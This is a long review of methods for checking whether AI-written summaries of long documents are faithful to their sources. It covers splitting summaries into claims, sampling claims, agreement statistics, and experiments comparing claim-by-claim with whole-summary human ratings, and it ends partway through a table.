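# Checking long AI summaries claim by claim: splitting, sampling and the cost of human review

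## Checking a long summary against its source: the task and the terms

Faithfulness checking means testing whether a summary contains only what its source document supports. It matters most when readers will never open the source, which is usually why they want a summary. Checking is slow for long documents, so researchers have looked for ways to make it cheaper and more consistent. They split the summary into small statements, have people judge each one separately, and sometimes have them judge only a sample.

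A typical case is a summary of about 230 words of a story of about 5,000. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) paid writers to summarize old science-fiction stories at roughly this length. Four writers described a story in which a body called the CPA prevents crimes instead of punishing them. One says that CPA hospitals treat offenders for free, and another says that the treatment is expensive. Both may be right if somebody other than the offender pays, but a checker would have to read the story to find out. One of the four expands the initials as "Crime Prevention Organization", where the other three have "Association". A single sentence elsewhere lists heat detectors, a gun and knife detector and chemical detectors, and each item could be right or wrong separately.

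A checker has to read the story before judging the summary, which takes 20 to 40 minutes. Wang and colleagues had the writers review one another's work partly to avoid paying for that reading twice. The checker then goes through the summary statement by statement, looking for a passage that supports each one. One passage is enough to confirm a statement, but the checker has to rule out the whole story before calling a statement fabricated. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, questioned five people who had done this work, and almost all thought it necessary to read the entire source first. They also searched it thoroughly before marking a statement wrong.

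### What counts as faithful

A summary is faithful when every statement in it either appears in the source document or follows from it. Krishna and colleagues, following the *SQuALITY* project, define a factual error as a statement that contradicts the source or is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. Their instructions to annotators illustrate the first kind of error with a story in which a man named Retief knocks out a man named Lemuel. A summary in which Lemuel knocks down Retief is wrong, even though it has the right people and the right event. The example of the second kind uses an encyclopedia passage on vitamin C that names several foods, including citrus fruits, kiwifruit and broccoli, but not apples. Annotators must mark the statement that apples contain vitamin C as an error, even though it is true, because the passage does not support it.

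A summary can therefore be faithful to its source without being true of the world. A faithful summary of the CPA story describes a society that never existed, and a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistake.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because readers bring their own knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. A summary of it credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament, which the article supports only for readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket. The paper puts such sentences in a separate category, which contained about 9% of the sentences examined, averaged over several models. Outright unfaithful sentences made up about 6% of the output of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. The decision whether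 to count sentences that rely on outside knowledge as errors could therefore change a reported error rate about as much as the outright errors do.

Studies also differ on what counts as faithful. The rating guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) let annotators consult credible outside references for general knowledge that the source assumes, and give the top faithfulness score to claims that either the source or such references support. The apple sentence might well pass under these guidelines. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same rule on outside knowledge.

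Salience is separate from faithfulness. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, define it as including all the important information in the source and nothing else. Wang and colleagues had people rate the two qualities separately, as "correctness" and "coverage", on a scale from 1 to 100. Summaries by BART, a language model of the time, averaged 34.8 for correctness and 15.6 for coverage, while human-written ones averaged 94.1 and 88.8. They thought BART scored higher on correctness than on coverage partly because its summaries were generic and had few specific details. A checker can find little to object to in a vague summary, so a good faithfulness score is not evidence that the summary is useful.

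### Whole summaries, single claims and samples of claims

In a whole-summary rating, the checker reads everything and gives one judgement, such as a number from 0 to 5. Claim-by-claim rating begins with decomposition, which means splitting the summary into claims. A claim is a small statement that a person can judge on its own as faithful or unfaithful to the source, and it is atomic when it holds one piece of information. Krishna and colleagues cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were mostly clauses. Their interface highlighted one unit at a time within the summary, and the annotator answered yes or no on whether it was faithful to the source. They estimated that a 24-word news summary holds two or three units. At that density, a 230-word summary would hold about 20 to 30.

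Partial annotation reduces the number of judgements by having people judge only some of the claims. The sampling fraction, f, is the share that one checker judges, so with 24 claims and f = 0.5 the checker judges 12. Krishna and colleagues gave each checker a different random sample of the claims. In early trials, this had produced more accurate scores than giving everyone the same claims.

The usual score for a summary is the share of its claims that are faithful:

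F = (number of faithful claims) / (number of claims)

If 23 of a summary's 24 claims are faithful, F is about 0.96. Under partial annotation, F is calculated from only the claims that somebody judged. Krishna and colleagues score a whole summarising system by averaging F over its summaries, which gives each summary the same weight whatever its length. Pooling all the claims first can give a different score when lengths vary. If one summary has 10 claims, two of them false, and another has 40 claims, all faithful, the average score is 0.90, but 96% of the claims are faithful. F also counts every claim equally, whether it concerns a drug dose or the colour of a door.

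The alternative to averaging is the all-or-nothing rule, under which a summary counts as faithful only if every claim in it is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give the example of a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence, which scores 0.67 by averaging and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. The difference matters more when someone compares systems. For example, two systems might each write ten summaries of 20 claims, with ten false claims per system.

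| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false claims fall | One in every summary | All ten in one summary |
| Average F | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Summaries that pass the all-or-nothing rule | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two systems are equal on average, but every summary from System A contains an error, compared with one in ten from System B.

In principle, a rater who can only label a whole summary "faithful" or "unfaithful" should follow the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues doubted that raters do. They took four collections of summaries that people had labelled this way, had five language models judge every sentence, and compared the human labels with both the average and the minimum of the sentence judgements. On two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models, and the differences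 were small.

The comparison relies on imperfect judges. Even the best model disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and a false alarm distorts the minimum more than the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much judging error their test could tolerate and found that all five models were within the limit. In a more direct check, an annotator reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unfaithful. So a human label of "faithful" on a whole summary often seems to mean something closer to "mostly faithful".

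### Two reasons for checking

People check summaries for two purposes, and the same evidence can be good for one and poor for the other. A system estimate is an estimate of the share of false claims across many summaries by one system. Someone choosing between two products needs it, as does a developer checking whether a new version is worse than the last. Clearing a summary means deciding that one summary has no errors that matter to its user, who may be about to file it in court or rely on it to treat a patient.

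Unread claims make an estimate for a whole system less precise, but checking more summaries can restore the precision. Checking other summaries doesn't help to clear a particular summary, because its unread claims remain unchecked. Average F suits system estimates. The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what clearing a summary requires, though it is too strict for many users, who would not mind a wrongly expanded acronym.

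Krishna and colleagues saw part of this problem. They warned that partial annotation may miss the faults in summaries with very few errors, but added that this limitation did not yet matter because the systems of the time made many errors. BART's correctness score of 34.8 supports that description. Ding and colleagues report 6% for GPT-5, but they used different documents and counted sentences, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 6% still suggests that summaries with few errors are now the norm.

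### Measures of agreement

Most of the evidence on checking methods concerns inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely different people's judgements of the same material match. Four statistics appear repeatedly in this evidence.

The standard deviation across annotators measures how much their scores for the same summary vary around the mean. It is zero when they all give the same score.

Cohen's kappa applies when two people sort the same items into categories, such as faithful and unfaithful. It is the agreement they reach beyond chance, as a share of the most they could reach beyond chance:

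κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*CADS* (2024), a literature review on dialogue summarization, explains that Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. With either measure, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The correction is large when one answer dominates, as it does in good summaries. If two checkers each answer "faithful" to 95% of claims at random, they will agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa will be zero. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), several people coded the methods of research papers. They agreed 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but kappa was only 0.51.

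Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.8 means the rankings agree on nine pairs in ten. Krishna and colleagues use it to test whether scores from a sample of claims rank summaries in the same order as scores from all of them.

All four have limits as evidence of accuracy. Two checkers can agree because both missed the same error. A high tau shows that a cheap method can rank summaries by quality, which helps with comparing systems but does little to establish that the top-ranked summary is free of errors.

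### Where the splitting came from

Researchers were splitting summaries into small units well before faithfulness became the main worry. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to measure salience. Annotators extract content units from several human-written reference summaries, weight each unit by the number of references that contain it, and then look for the units in the summary under test. The work is expensive and requires expertise. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) offered a cheaper, sampling-based version for crowd workers in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*.

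In 2022 Liu and colleagues made the units smaller and called them atomic content units. In their procedure, an expert writes out the individual facts in a reference summary, each with the minimum context it needs, and crowd workers then mark which of those facts appear in a system's summary. The score is the number of matched facts divided by the number of facts in the reference. They reported high agreement between the workers, which they attributed to how simple it is to judge whether a single fact is present in a text.

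Faithfulness checking uses the same small units and yes-or-no question, but the claims come from the system's summary and the checker looks for them in the source document. This takes more work than matching against a reference summary. An expert can write the units for a reference summary once and reuse them for every system, and the worker who matches them compares two short texts. In faithfulness checking, each new system summary has to be split separately, and the source document may run to 5,000 words.

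### How researchers were checking long summaries

Human evaluation of long summaries was still uncommon by 2022. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers, published between June 2018 and September 2022, that tested summarising systems on datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody had evaluated the long summaries by hand. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation at all, and 17 had it only for short summaries.

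Of the 44 papers that had people evaluate long summaries, 37 had them judge the whole summary, either by rating it on a scale (24 papers) or by choosing between two summaries (13). Only six used smaller units such as sentences. Although 33 papers had more than one annotator per summary, just 12 reported how well the annotators agreed, and two released the raw judgements. Most papers had people judge fewer than 50 summaries. Twenty of the surveyed papers explained these limits by describing human evaluation of long summaries as slow, difficult or expensive.

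The later surveys cover a wider range of long or open-ended text, for which human evaluation has become less common. Mei and colleagues found that 61% of papers on long-form generation at the main computational linguistics conferences included human evaluation in 2023, and 43% in 2025. Only about half of the papers they examined closely gave the guidelines that annotators used.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025 across 3,334 papers on text generation, with a dip in summarization too. Over the same years, the share of papers using language models as judges rose from under 1% to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared the models' judgments with people's.

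## How a summary is split into claims, and what splitting loses

Before anyone can judge claims one at a time, a person or a program has to write the list of claims. Methods for doing this disagree about how many claims a summary contains. A short invented summary is enough to show how far apart they are:

> The dam cracked in March, and the engineer Lena Roth warned the mayor and resigned. He ignored her because repairs would have delayed the election.

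### Three ways to split the same summary

The simplest method is to cut the summary at conjunctions and punctuation, as Krishna and colleagues do. Here that gives five units: "The dam cracked in March", "and the engineer Lena Roth warned the mayor", "and resigned", "He ignored her" and "because repairs would have delayed the election". Cutting keeps the original wording, so it cannot introduce a new mistake. But some of the units mean little alone. For example, "and resigned" has no subject. Krishna and colleagues' checkers could still judge these units because they saw each one inside the full summary.

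Other researchers have a language model write the claims. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023 to score machine-written biographies, uses a model to turn each sentence into short statements of single facts. Later methods add decontextualisation: the model also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the summary. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, did this for AI-written summaries of 26 recent books. They instructed the model GPT-4 to refer to everyone by name, to include the relevant time, place and cause "whenever possible", and to keep each claim to two sentences at most. Under instructions like these, a model might produce seven claims from the dam summary:

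1. The dam cracked in March.
2. Lena Roth is an engineer.
3. Lena Roth warned the mayor about the dam.
4. Lena Roth resigned.
5. The mayor ignored Lena Roth's warning.
6. Repairs to the dam would have delayed the election.
7. The mayor ignored the warning because repairs would have delayed the election.

A checker can use this list without the summary. The model also added that the warning was "about the dam", which isn't in the summary. Most readers would infer the same thing, but the checker is now judging the model's reading of the summary as well as the summary itself.

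Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *QAPyramid*, split summaries into question-and-answer pairs built around verbs, to leave less to the splitter's judgement. A program finds the verbs, and for each one an annotator writes up to five questions about who did what, to whom, when and why, and answers them from the sentence. "Cracked" gives two pairs, one for what cracked (the dam) and one for when (in March). "Warned" gives two more, "resigned" one, "ignored" three and "delayed" two, which makes ten. Two other annotators checked each pair and agreed about 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to measure salience, so they split reference summaries, as in the Pyramid method. They note that it would also work for faithfulness.

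The table shows how one mistake changes the dam summary's score. In one case, the summary gives the wrong month for the crack, which happened in May. In the other, it gets the engineer's surname wrong, and the checker marks every unit that contains the wrong name as false.

| Way of splitting | Units | Score if the month is wrong | Score if the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
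| Cuts at conjunctions and punctuation | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model-written claims, decontextualised | 7 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Splitting the summary into smaller claims makes the wrong month count for less in the score. Decontextualisation copies the wrong name into four of the seven claims, so that error lowers the score more than it otherwise would. A score of 0.86 therefore means little unless the reader knows how the claims were made. A company that changed its claim extractor between two versions of a product could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in faithfulness.

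Real methods differ by more than this. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several across six test settings, taking a few of the figures from an earlier study. The average number of claims per text ranged from 1.66 for the coarsest method to 22.92 for FActScore. The paper's own trained model produced about eight.

The choice of unit also changes published scores. Zhang and colleagues obtained an average of 17 question-and-answer pairs per reference summary, compared with the 11 atomic content units experts had earlier written for the same summaries. Five summarising systems scored between 0.46 and 0.56 with the pairs and between 0.35 and 0.43 with the units. Some of the difference comes from partial credit, because for 21% of verbs a system's summary contained some of the pairs but not all. Zhang and colleagues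 also gave more lenient instructions, and one piece of information could earn credit under two verbs, so the size of the unit probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Grading by sentence instead of by claim has a larger effect. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade all the biographies against Wikipedia. Gemini's own biographies scored 0.72 by claim and 0.46 by sentence. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they graded only objective claims but kept every sentence. The size of the gap is still unsurprising, because if errors fall at random, a sentence with 2.4 claims, each with a 0.72 chance of being right, is entirely right about 46% of the time.

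### How good the extracted claims are

A list of claims can stand in for a summary if the list is complete, each claim is faithful to the summary and understandable alone, and no claim repeats another. A faithful claim keeps the summary's meaning, even where the summary is wrong. A claim that distorts the summary can make a correct summary look wrong, or hide an error by replacing it with something true.

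Many researchers would also require claims to be atomic, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, do not, because they see no clear point at which to stop splitting. The statement that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but further splitting could produce claims such as "California exists".

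Kim and colleagues checked their own extraction by taking 100 claims at random and tracing each to its summary. They found nothing added or wrong, which they report as 100% precision, though a sample of 100 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. They then compared 20 summaries against the extracted claims and found that the claims left out 14 of the 371 sentences (3.8%). Twelve of these were generic, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and two contained minor details.

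Counting only the sentences that are missing entirely understates the loss, because a claim list can also drop part of a sentence. Kim and colleagues noticed some missing clauses and judged them harmless, but had no agreed unit for counting them. Some of the losses in their published examples seem less harmless. In the model Mixtral's summary of the novel *Divine Rivals*, a brother and sister quarrel over a war. She wants to write about the soldiers' bravery, and he wants to expose a goddess who is manipulating the young. The claim list records only that the two had differing views on the war and the goddess, so a checker never sees the specific details, which are the most likely to be wrong.

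One item in the same list, "Dacre, the god of the Underlings," isn't a claim. In the summary, Dacre is the enemy a town is preparing to fight. The extractor separated the name from the battle and left another claim in which the enemy is unknown.

Metropolitansky and Larson made a larger comparison, using long answers to questions instead of summaries. They ran their own extraction method, Claimify, and three earlier ones, DnD, SAFE and VeriScore, on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four methods. They measured how many claims followed from the text and how many of the text's checkable details appeared in the claims.

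| Method | Claims assessed | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o also did the grading, but the researchers' own judgements matched it on 75 of 80 claims for the first measure and on 97% of the labels they reviewed for the second. Precision alone is a poor guide, since nearly all of VeriScore's claims were sound but it missed 44% of the details. DnD had the best coverage, but about 3,000 of its claims, or 11%, did not follow from the text. By comparison, Ding and colleagues found 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful. The units and texts differ, but when the summariser is good and the extractor is poor, many of the false claims on a list could be the extractor's own. Newer models than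 GPT-4o may well do better.

Claimify also drops any sentence whose meaning the model can't settle from the context. For example, a sentence might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, without making clear whether each company did both. Dropping such sentences is reasonable when the aim is to look up facts on the web. In faithfulness checking, it means a sentence that could mislead a reader goes unchecked, so it would be better to pass the sentence to a person.

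It can be hard to tell from reading a claim whether it can be understood alone. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but if Smith said so in a podcast about electric vehicles, a checker might find him opposing regulation of something else and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore wrote the fullest version of each claim, searched separately for evidence on the short and full versions, and compared the verdicts. All four methods did acceptably on about 80% of claims. For the rest, either the verdict changed or the evidence behind the short claim did not support the full one. A checker with a single source document is less likely to find unrelated evidence, although a long novel may have several scenes that seem to fit a vague claim.

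In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers and found 12.68% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous name or term. In one answer, the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without that condition.

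This need not conflict with the perfect precision in *FABLES*. Someone who checks only whether a claim can be traced to the text may accept the gold claim, even though its meaning has changed.

Lost conditions can change verdicts. Liu and colleagues had people complete the faulty facts in a second set of 1,168, then ran an automatic fact-checker on the old and new versions. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the corrected facts. Overall, the checker rated far fewer facts as supported and many more as contradicted, so incomplete extraction had made the answers look better than they were. Liu and colleagues had deliberately filled this set with answers that SAFE handled badly. If the verdict also changed for 24.9% of the faulty facts in the first set, about 3% of all verdicts in that set would change.

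Repetition is the main weakness of very fine splitting. Magomere and colleagues split 25 model-written answers (429 sentences) by four methods and had three co-authors rate the results without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's claims were about as complete as any, but they scored near zero for uniqueness, and some were trivial, such as a claim that 12 February 2025 is a date. Verb-based units repeat less, but about a tenth of the *QAPyramid* data still contained duplicate pairs, which the researchers removed by hand. Repeats waste a checker's time and distort the score, because a fact that appears three times counts three times.

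### What disappears between the claims

Even a list that meets all four requirements can lose part of what the summary conveys. Suppose the mayor actually ignored the engineer because he distrusted her figures, although repairs would have delayed the election. Claims 1 to 6 are then true and claim 7 is false, so the summary would get a perfect score if the extractor left out claim 7. The order of events is even easier to lose. The summary implies that Roth warned the mayor before she resigned, but no claim on any of the lists above would be false if she had resigned first.

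How often splitting loses the links between facts is uncertain, but it isn't rare. In the 451 facts from SAFE, Liu and colleagues counted an average of 1.24 missing links of time, cause or condition per answer, against 24.5 extracted facts. Mistakes about such links are also common. Of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 11.2% concerned cause and effect. One said that a woman's abusive former boyfriend became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, but in the book he became a suspect because he had abused her. Splitting that claim further could turn it into three true statements: he was abusive, he became a suspect, and the killings were meticulous.

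Magomere and colleagues tried to preserve the links between claims by training an extractor to identify relations such as cause, time and comparison before it writes any claims. The extractor works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, and they acknowledge that it may miss relations that run across a longer text.

Checking claims one at a time cannot catch problems with order and emphasis, which are properties of the whole summary. Kim and colleagues also asked annotators, who had read the books, for a general comment on each list of claims. The annotators complained about chronology in a third of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 62% of those by Mixtral. They also complained that between 19% and 46% of summaries, depending on the model, focused too much on minor matters. One annotator found most of the claims from a GPT-4 summary true, but added that someone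 who had not read the book would not understand it.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a list of claims taken from the summary can't include what the summary leaves out. Annotators reported important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, even though about nine in ten of its claims were faithful, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. One summary failed to mention that two of its characters were the same person. An omission does not make a summary unfaithful under the definition used here, but it can make the summary unsafe to rely on. For example, a summary of a drug trial could report the benefits accurately but leave out that the trial stopped early because of side effects, and every claim in it would pass. Finding an omission requires either a reader who knows the source or a list of claims made from something else, such as the reference summaries in the Pyramid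 method.

### Whether to stop at sentences

Using whole sentences avoids most of these problems, because nothing has to be extracted and links within a sentence are kept. *DeepFact* and *STORYSUMM*, two projects on checking AI-written text, chose sentences either to avoid the noise of extraction or because finer claims had helped little.

Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, provide some support from research on measuring salience. They split reference summaries in several ways, used a model to check which pieces appeared in systems' summaries, and correlated the results with human Pyramid scores. For comparing whole systems, plain sentences gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, and units written by people gave 0.95 to 0.99. For ranking individual summaries, the results depended on the length of the references. With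 references of about 20 words, the correlation was 0.37 for sentences and 0.70 for human-written units. In the collection with the longest references, it was 0.73 and 0.76. The human scores were based on the same human-written units, which gave those units an advantage throughout, so sentences may be slightly better than they appear. But the test measured which content a summary includes, and a sentence can match the right topic and still have a detail wrong.

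Smaller units make errors easier to locate, because a long sentence can contain several facts and one verdict on it does not show which of them is false. Large extracted claims have the same problem. *FABLES* allowed a verdict of "partial support", and annotators gave it to 417 of the 3,158 claims, compared with 248 that they called unfaithful. The share of faithful claims is 77% if partly supported claims count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. Smaller claims would have settled many of these cases, but they would have required more judgements.

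Smaller units also help some automatic checkers. Bouchard and colleagues tested detectors that look for errors by comparing a model's answer with its other answers to the same question. They measured how often a detector gives a true unit a higher confidence score than a false one; guessing would score 0.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the best detector reached 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences.

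The tests by Magomere and colleagues suggest that splitting can be too coarse or too fine. With the coarsest method, which often left an entire answer unsplit, the checker caught only 8% of the Copilot answers that contained unsupported material. With the researchers' own finer claims, it caught 50% but also wrongly rejected 39% of the sound answers. The two set-ups differed in more than claim size. FActScore's very fine claims had an average accuracy score of 65.5, compared with 71.8 for the researchers' own. All of these checkers were programs, and the best claim size may be different for human reviewers.

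When estimating a system's performance, using the same splitting method throughout matters more than which method is chosen, as long as the extractor treats every system alike. Clearing a single summary is more demanding, because one condition lost in splitting may contain the error that matters. A person can compare the claims with the summary before checking starts, which adds work but is much quicker than reading the source. Automatic repair takes less human effort but leaves some faults. Liu and colleagues used three models to flag bad extractions and then had the facts rewritten. On their deliberately difficult set, this cut the share of incomplete facts from 57% to 23%, as judged by GPT-4o.

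## Experiments comparing claim-by-claim and whole-summary ratings

Splitting a summary into claims takes extra work and can lose part of its meaning. The main hope is that, in return, raters will agree more closely because each question is smaller. Krishna and colleagues tested this by collecting both claim-by-claim and whole-summary ratings for the same 120 long summaries.

### Rating the same summaries both ways

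The summaries covered the *SQuALITY* stories and biomedical papers from the PubMed database. In each set, people had written some of the summaries and two language models had written the rest. The models that summarized the biomedical papers copied much of their wording from them. In one model's summaries, 74% of the word pairs also appeared in the paper, and in the other's, 87% did, compared with 54% in human-written abstracts. Krishna and colleagues therefore stopped the models from copying any run of six words in half of their biomedical summaries.

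The whole-summary ratings of story summaries were scores from 1 to 100 that Wang and colleagues had already collected from three people per summary. For the biomedical papers, three hired readers with experience of reading research papers each scored every summary from 0 to 5. Other people did the claim-by-claim rating, and three of them judged every unit in each summary. The table shows how much the three people's scores for a summary varied on average, after conversion to a 100-point scale.

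| Summaries | Standard deviation, whole-summary rating | Standard deviation, claim-by-claim rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Claim-by-claim rating reduced the spread by 63% for stories, but by only 21% for biomedical summaries with copying blocked. The reduction was probably smaller because the technical subject made the judgements harder. Rewording alone can't explain the difference, since the story summaries shared even fewer word pairs with their sources (16%).

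All three people gave the same answer for 82% of individual story claims and 74% of biomedical ones. If they had answered at random, all three would have matched 25% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the story claims and 0.53 for the biomedical ones.

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. For the stories, human-written summaries came first, followed by BART-DPR (a version of BART that first retrieves relevant passages) and then plain BART. The methods also agreed on the order for the biomedical summaries with copying blocked. Whole-summary ratings were noisier but good enough to rank systems that differed this much.

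### How much of the gain is arithmetic

Krishna and colleagues deliberately used separate groups for the biomedical papers, because people who had just judged every clause might have carried those judgements over to the whole summary. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the result. The claim-by-claim annotators had passed a test that required classifying at least 85% of clauses correctly, half of which contained planted errors. They also worked with software that highlighted possibly relevant passages in the source. Two of the whole-summary raters for the biomedical papers had doctorates in biomedical fields. It is hard to say which method these differences favoured.

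The scales also differed. One step on a scale from 0 to 5 is 20 points when converted to a 100-point scale, so two raters who nearly agree can appear to disagree widely. Raters also have to decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of studies that had people rate AI output, lists this difficulty among the weaknesses researchers reported and recommends breaking broad criteria into specific questions.

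A more basic problem is that averaging many yes-or-no answers reduces the spread by itself. If the errors in the answers are independent, the spread of the average is

standard deviation of the average = (standard deviation of one answer) / √(number of answers)

Suppose three people judge whether each of 24 claims is faithful by tossing a coin. One toss, scored 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the average of 24 tosses has a standard deviation of 50/√24, or about 10. These three people's scores would therefore show less spread than the whole-summary raters' scores in every row of the table, even if none of the three had opened the source.

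Averaging accounts for much of the advantage of claim-by-claim ratings, even though the real annotators' kappas show that they were not guessing. The three annotators split two to one on 18% of the story claims, which gives a standard deviation of about 24 points for a single claim, compared with 18.5 for whole-summary ratings. If the disagreements fell at random, averaging over 24 claims would reduce the standard deviation to about 5 points. The reported figure is a little higher, at 6.8, perhaps because some annotators were consistently stricter than others, a difference that averaging each person's answers cannot remove.

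The reduction improves a system estimate for the same arithmetical reason that an exam with 24 questions measures a student better than an exam with one. If the story figures are taken at face value, a researcher would need about seven whole-summary raters to match the precision of one claim-by-claim rater. For the biomedical summaries with copying blocked, fewer than two would be enough.

These ratios assume that both kinds of score separate good summaries from bad ones equally well, which a low spread doesn't establish. Two raters who give every summary 80 points agree perfectly, but their scores don't distinguish one summary from another. A milder version of this occurred in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, where two observers rated 52 AI summaries of patients' notes from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and accuracy. Their averages were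 4.96 and 4.58, and they gave the same rating 73% of the time, but a weighted version of Cohen's kappa was 0.13. The summaries may all have been good, but if some were worse than others, these ratings would be a poor way to identify them.

Averaging claim scores can also shrink the differences between summaries' scores. A summary with five false claims out of 24 scores 79, although a reader might give it 30. Suppose a good and a bad summary differ by 40 points in whole-summary ratings, with a standard deviation of 18.5, and by 10 points in claim scores, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The gap is then about 2.2 standard deviations for whole-summary ratings and only 1.5 for claim scores, so whole-summary ratings separate the two summaries better even though they are noisier. In Wang and colleagues' ratings, human-written summaries averaged nearly 60 points more than BART's for correctness,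 a gap much larger than a standard deviation of 18.5.

Another result from Krishna and colleagues partly addresses this concern. For each summary, they repeatedly drew three annotators at random from the three who had rated it, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results each time. They took the middle 95% of the recalculated results as a confidence interval. Claim-by-claim rating gave narrower intervals for each system's average score, which the smaller spread would produce anyway. It also gave narrower intervals for the correlation between human scores and automatic measures of quality. On the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in this correlation was 0.15 for claim-by-claim rating and 0.35 for whole-summary rating.

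The correlations are more informative because squeezing all the scores closer together by the same proportion doesn't change them. If annotators had disagreed a lot compared with the differences between summaries, changing the annotators would have reordered the summaries and changed the correlation a lot. The correlation changed less with claim scores than with whole-summary ratings, so the claim scores seem to have separated the summaries more consistently.

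The intervals account only for chance differences in who rated each summary. Krishna and colleagues kept the same summaries throughout, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with other stories and papers. They also don't account for mistakes that all the annotators share. For example, the annotators in the *STORYSUMM* project agreed closely but still missed errors.

### Agreement on single facts and sentences

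Measuring agreement on one small unit at a time avoids the problem of averaging. Liu and colleagues did this for atomic content units, the single facts that crowd workers look for in a summary. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if their answers were shuffled among all the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffling. Scores that are close together therefore don't produce a high alpha if they hardly distinguish between items.

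Alpha was 0.75 for single units and 0.76 for the summary scores calculated from them, so averaging barely raised alpha. It averaged 0.66 in an earlier collection that also used small content units and 0.49 in another earlier collection that used ratings from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues had workers from the same pool rate whole summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5, which allows a closer comparison. Alpha was 0.27 when the workers rated how well a summary matched a reference summary, the nearest equivalent to looking for content units. It was 0.22 when they rated how well the summary covered the article, and 0.35 when they rated how much they liked the summary without seeing the article.

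The whole-summary ratings also seem to have measured something other than coverage. A rater's taste can affect them more than it affects the answer to a question about a single fact. Across the systems, the coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with the ratings of people who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with the length of the summary. Among four workers whom Liu and colleagues examined more closely, a worker's coverage ratings correlated better with how much that worker liked the summaries (0.40) than with other people's coverage ratings (0.19).

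These experiments all concern salience in short news summaries, mostly of 55 to 80 words. Looking for a content unit in a short summary is easier than checking a claim against a long source.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the experiment on long summaries, although it used medical answers and measured correctness by current medical knowledge instead of faithfulness to a source. The study used 100 real questions from patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated whole answers and, in separate rounds, up to six sentences from each answer. The same people did both tasks on the same five-point scale, which removes two of the main doubts about the earlier comparison.

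The table gives their agreement after Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three.

| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

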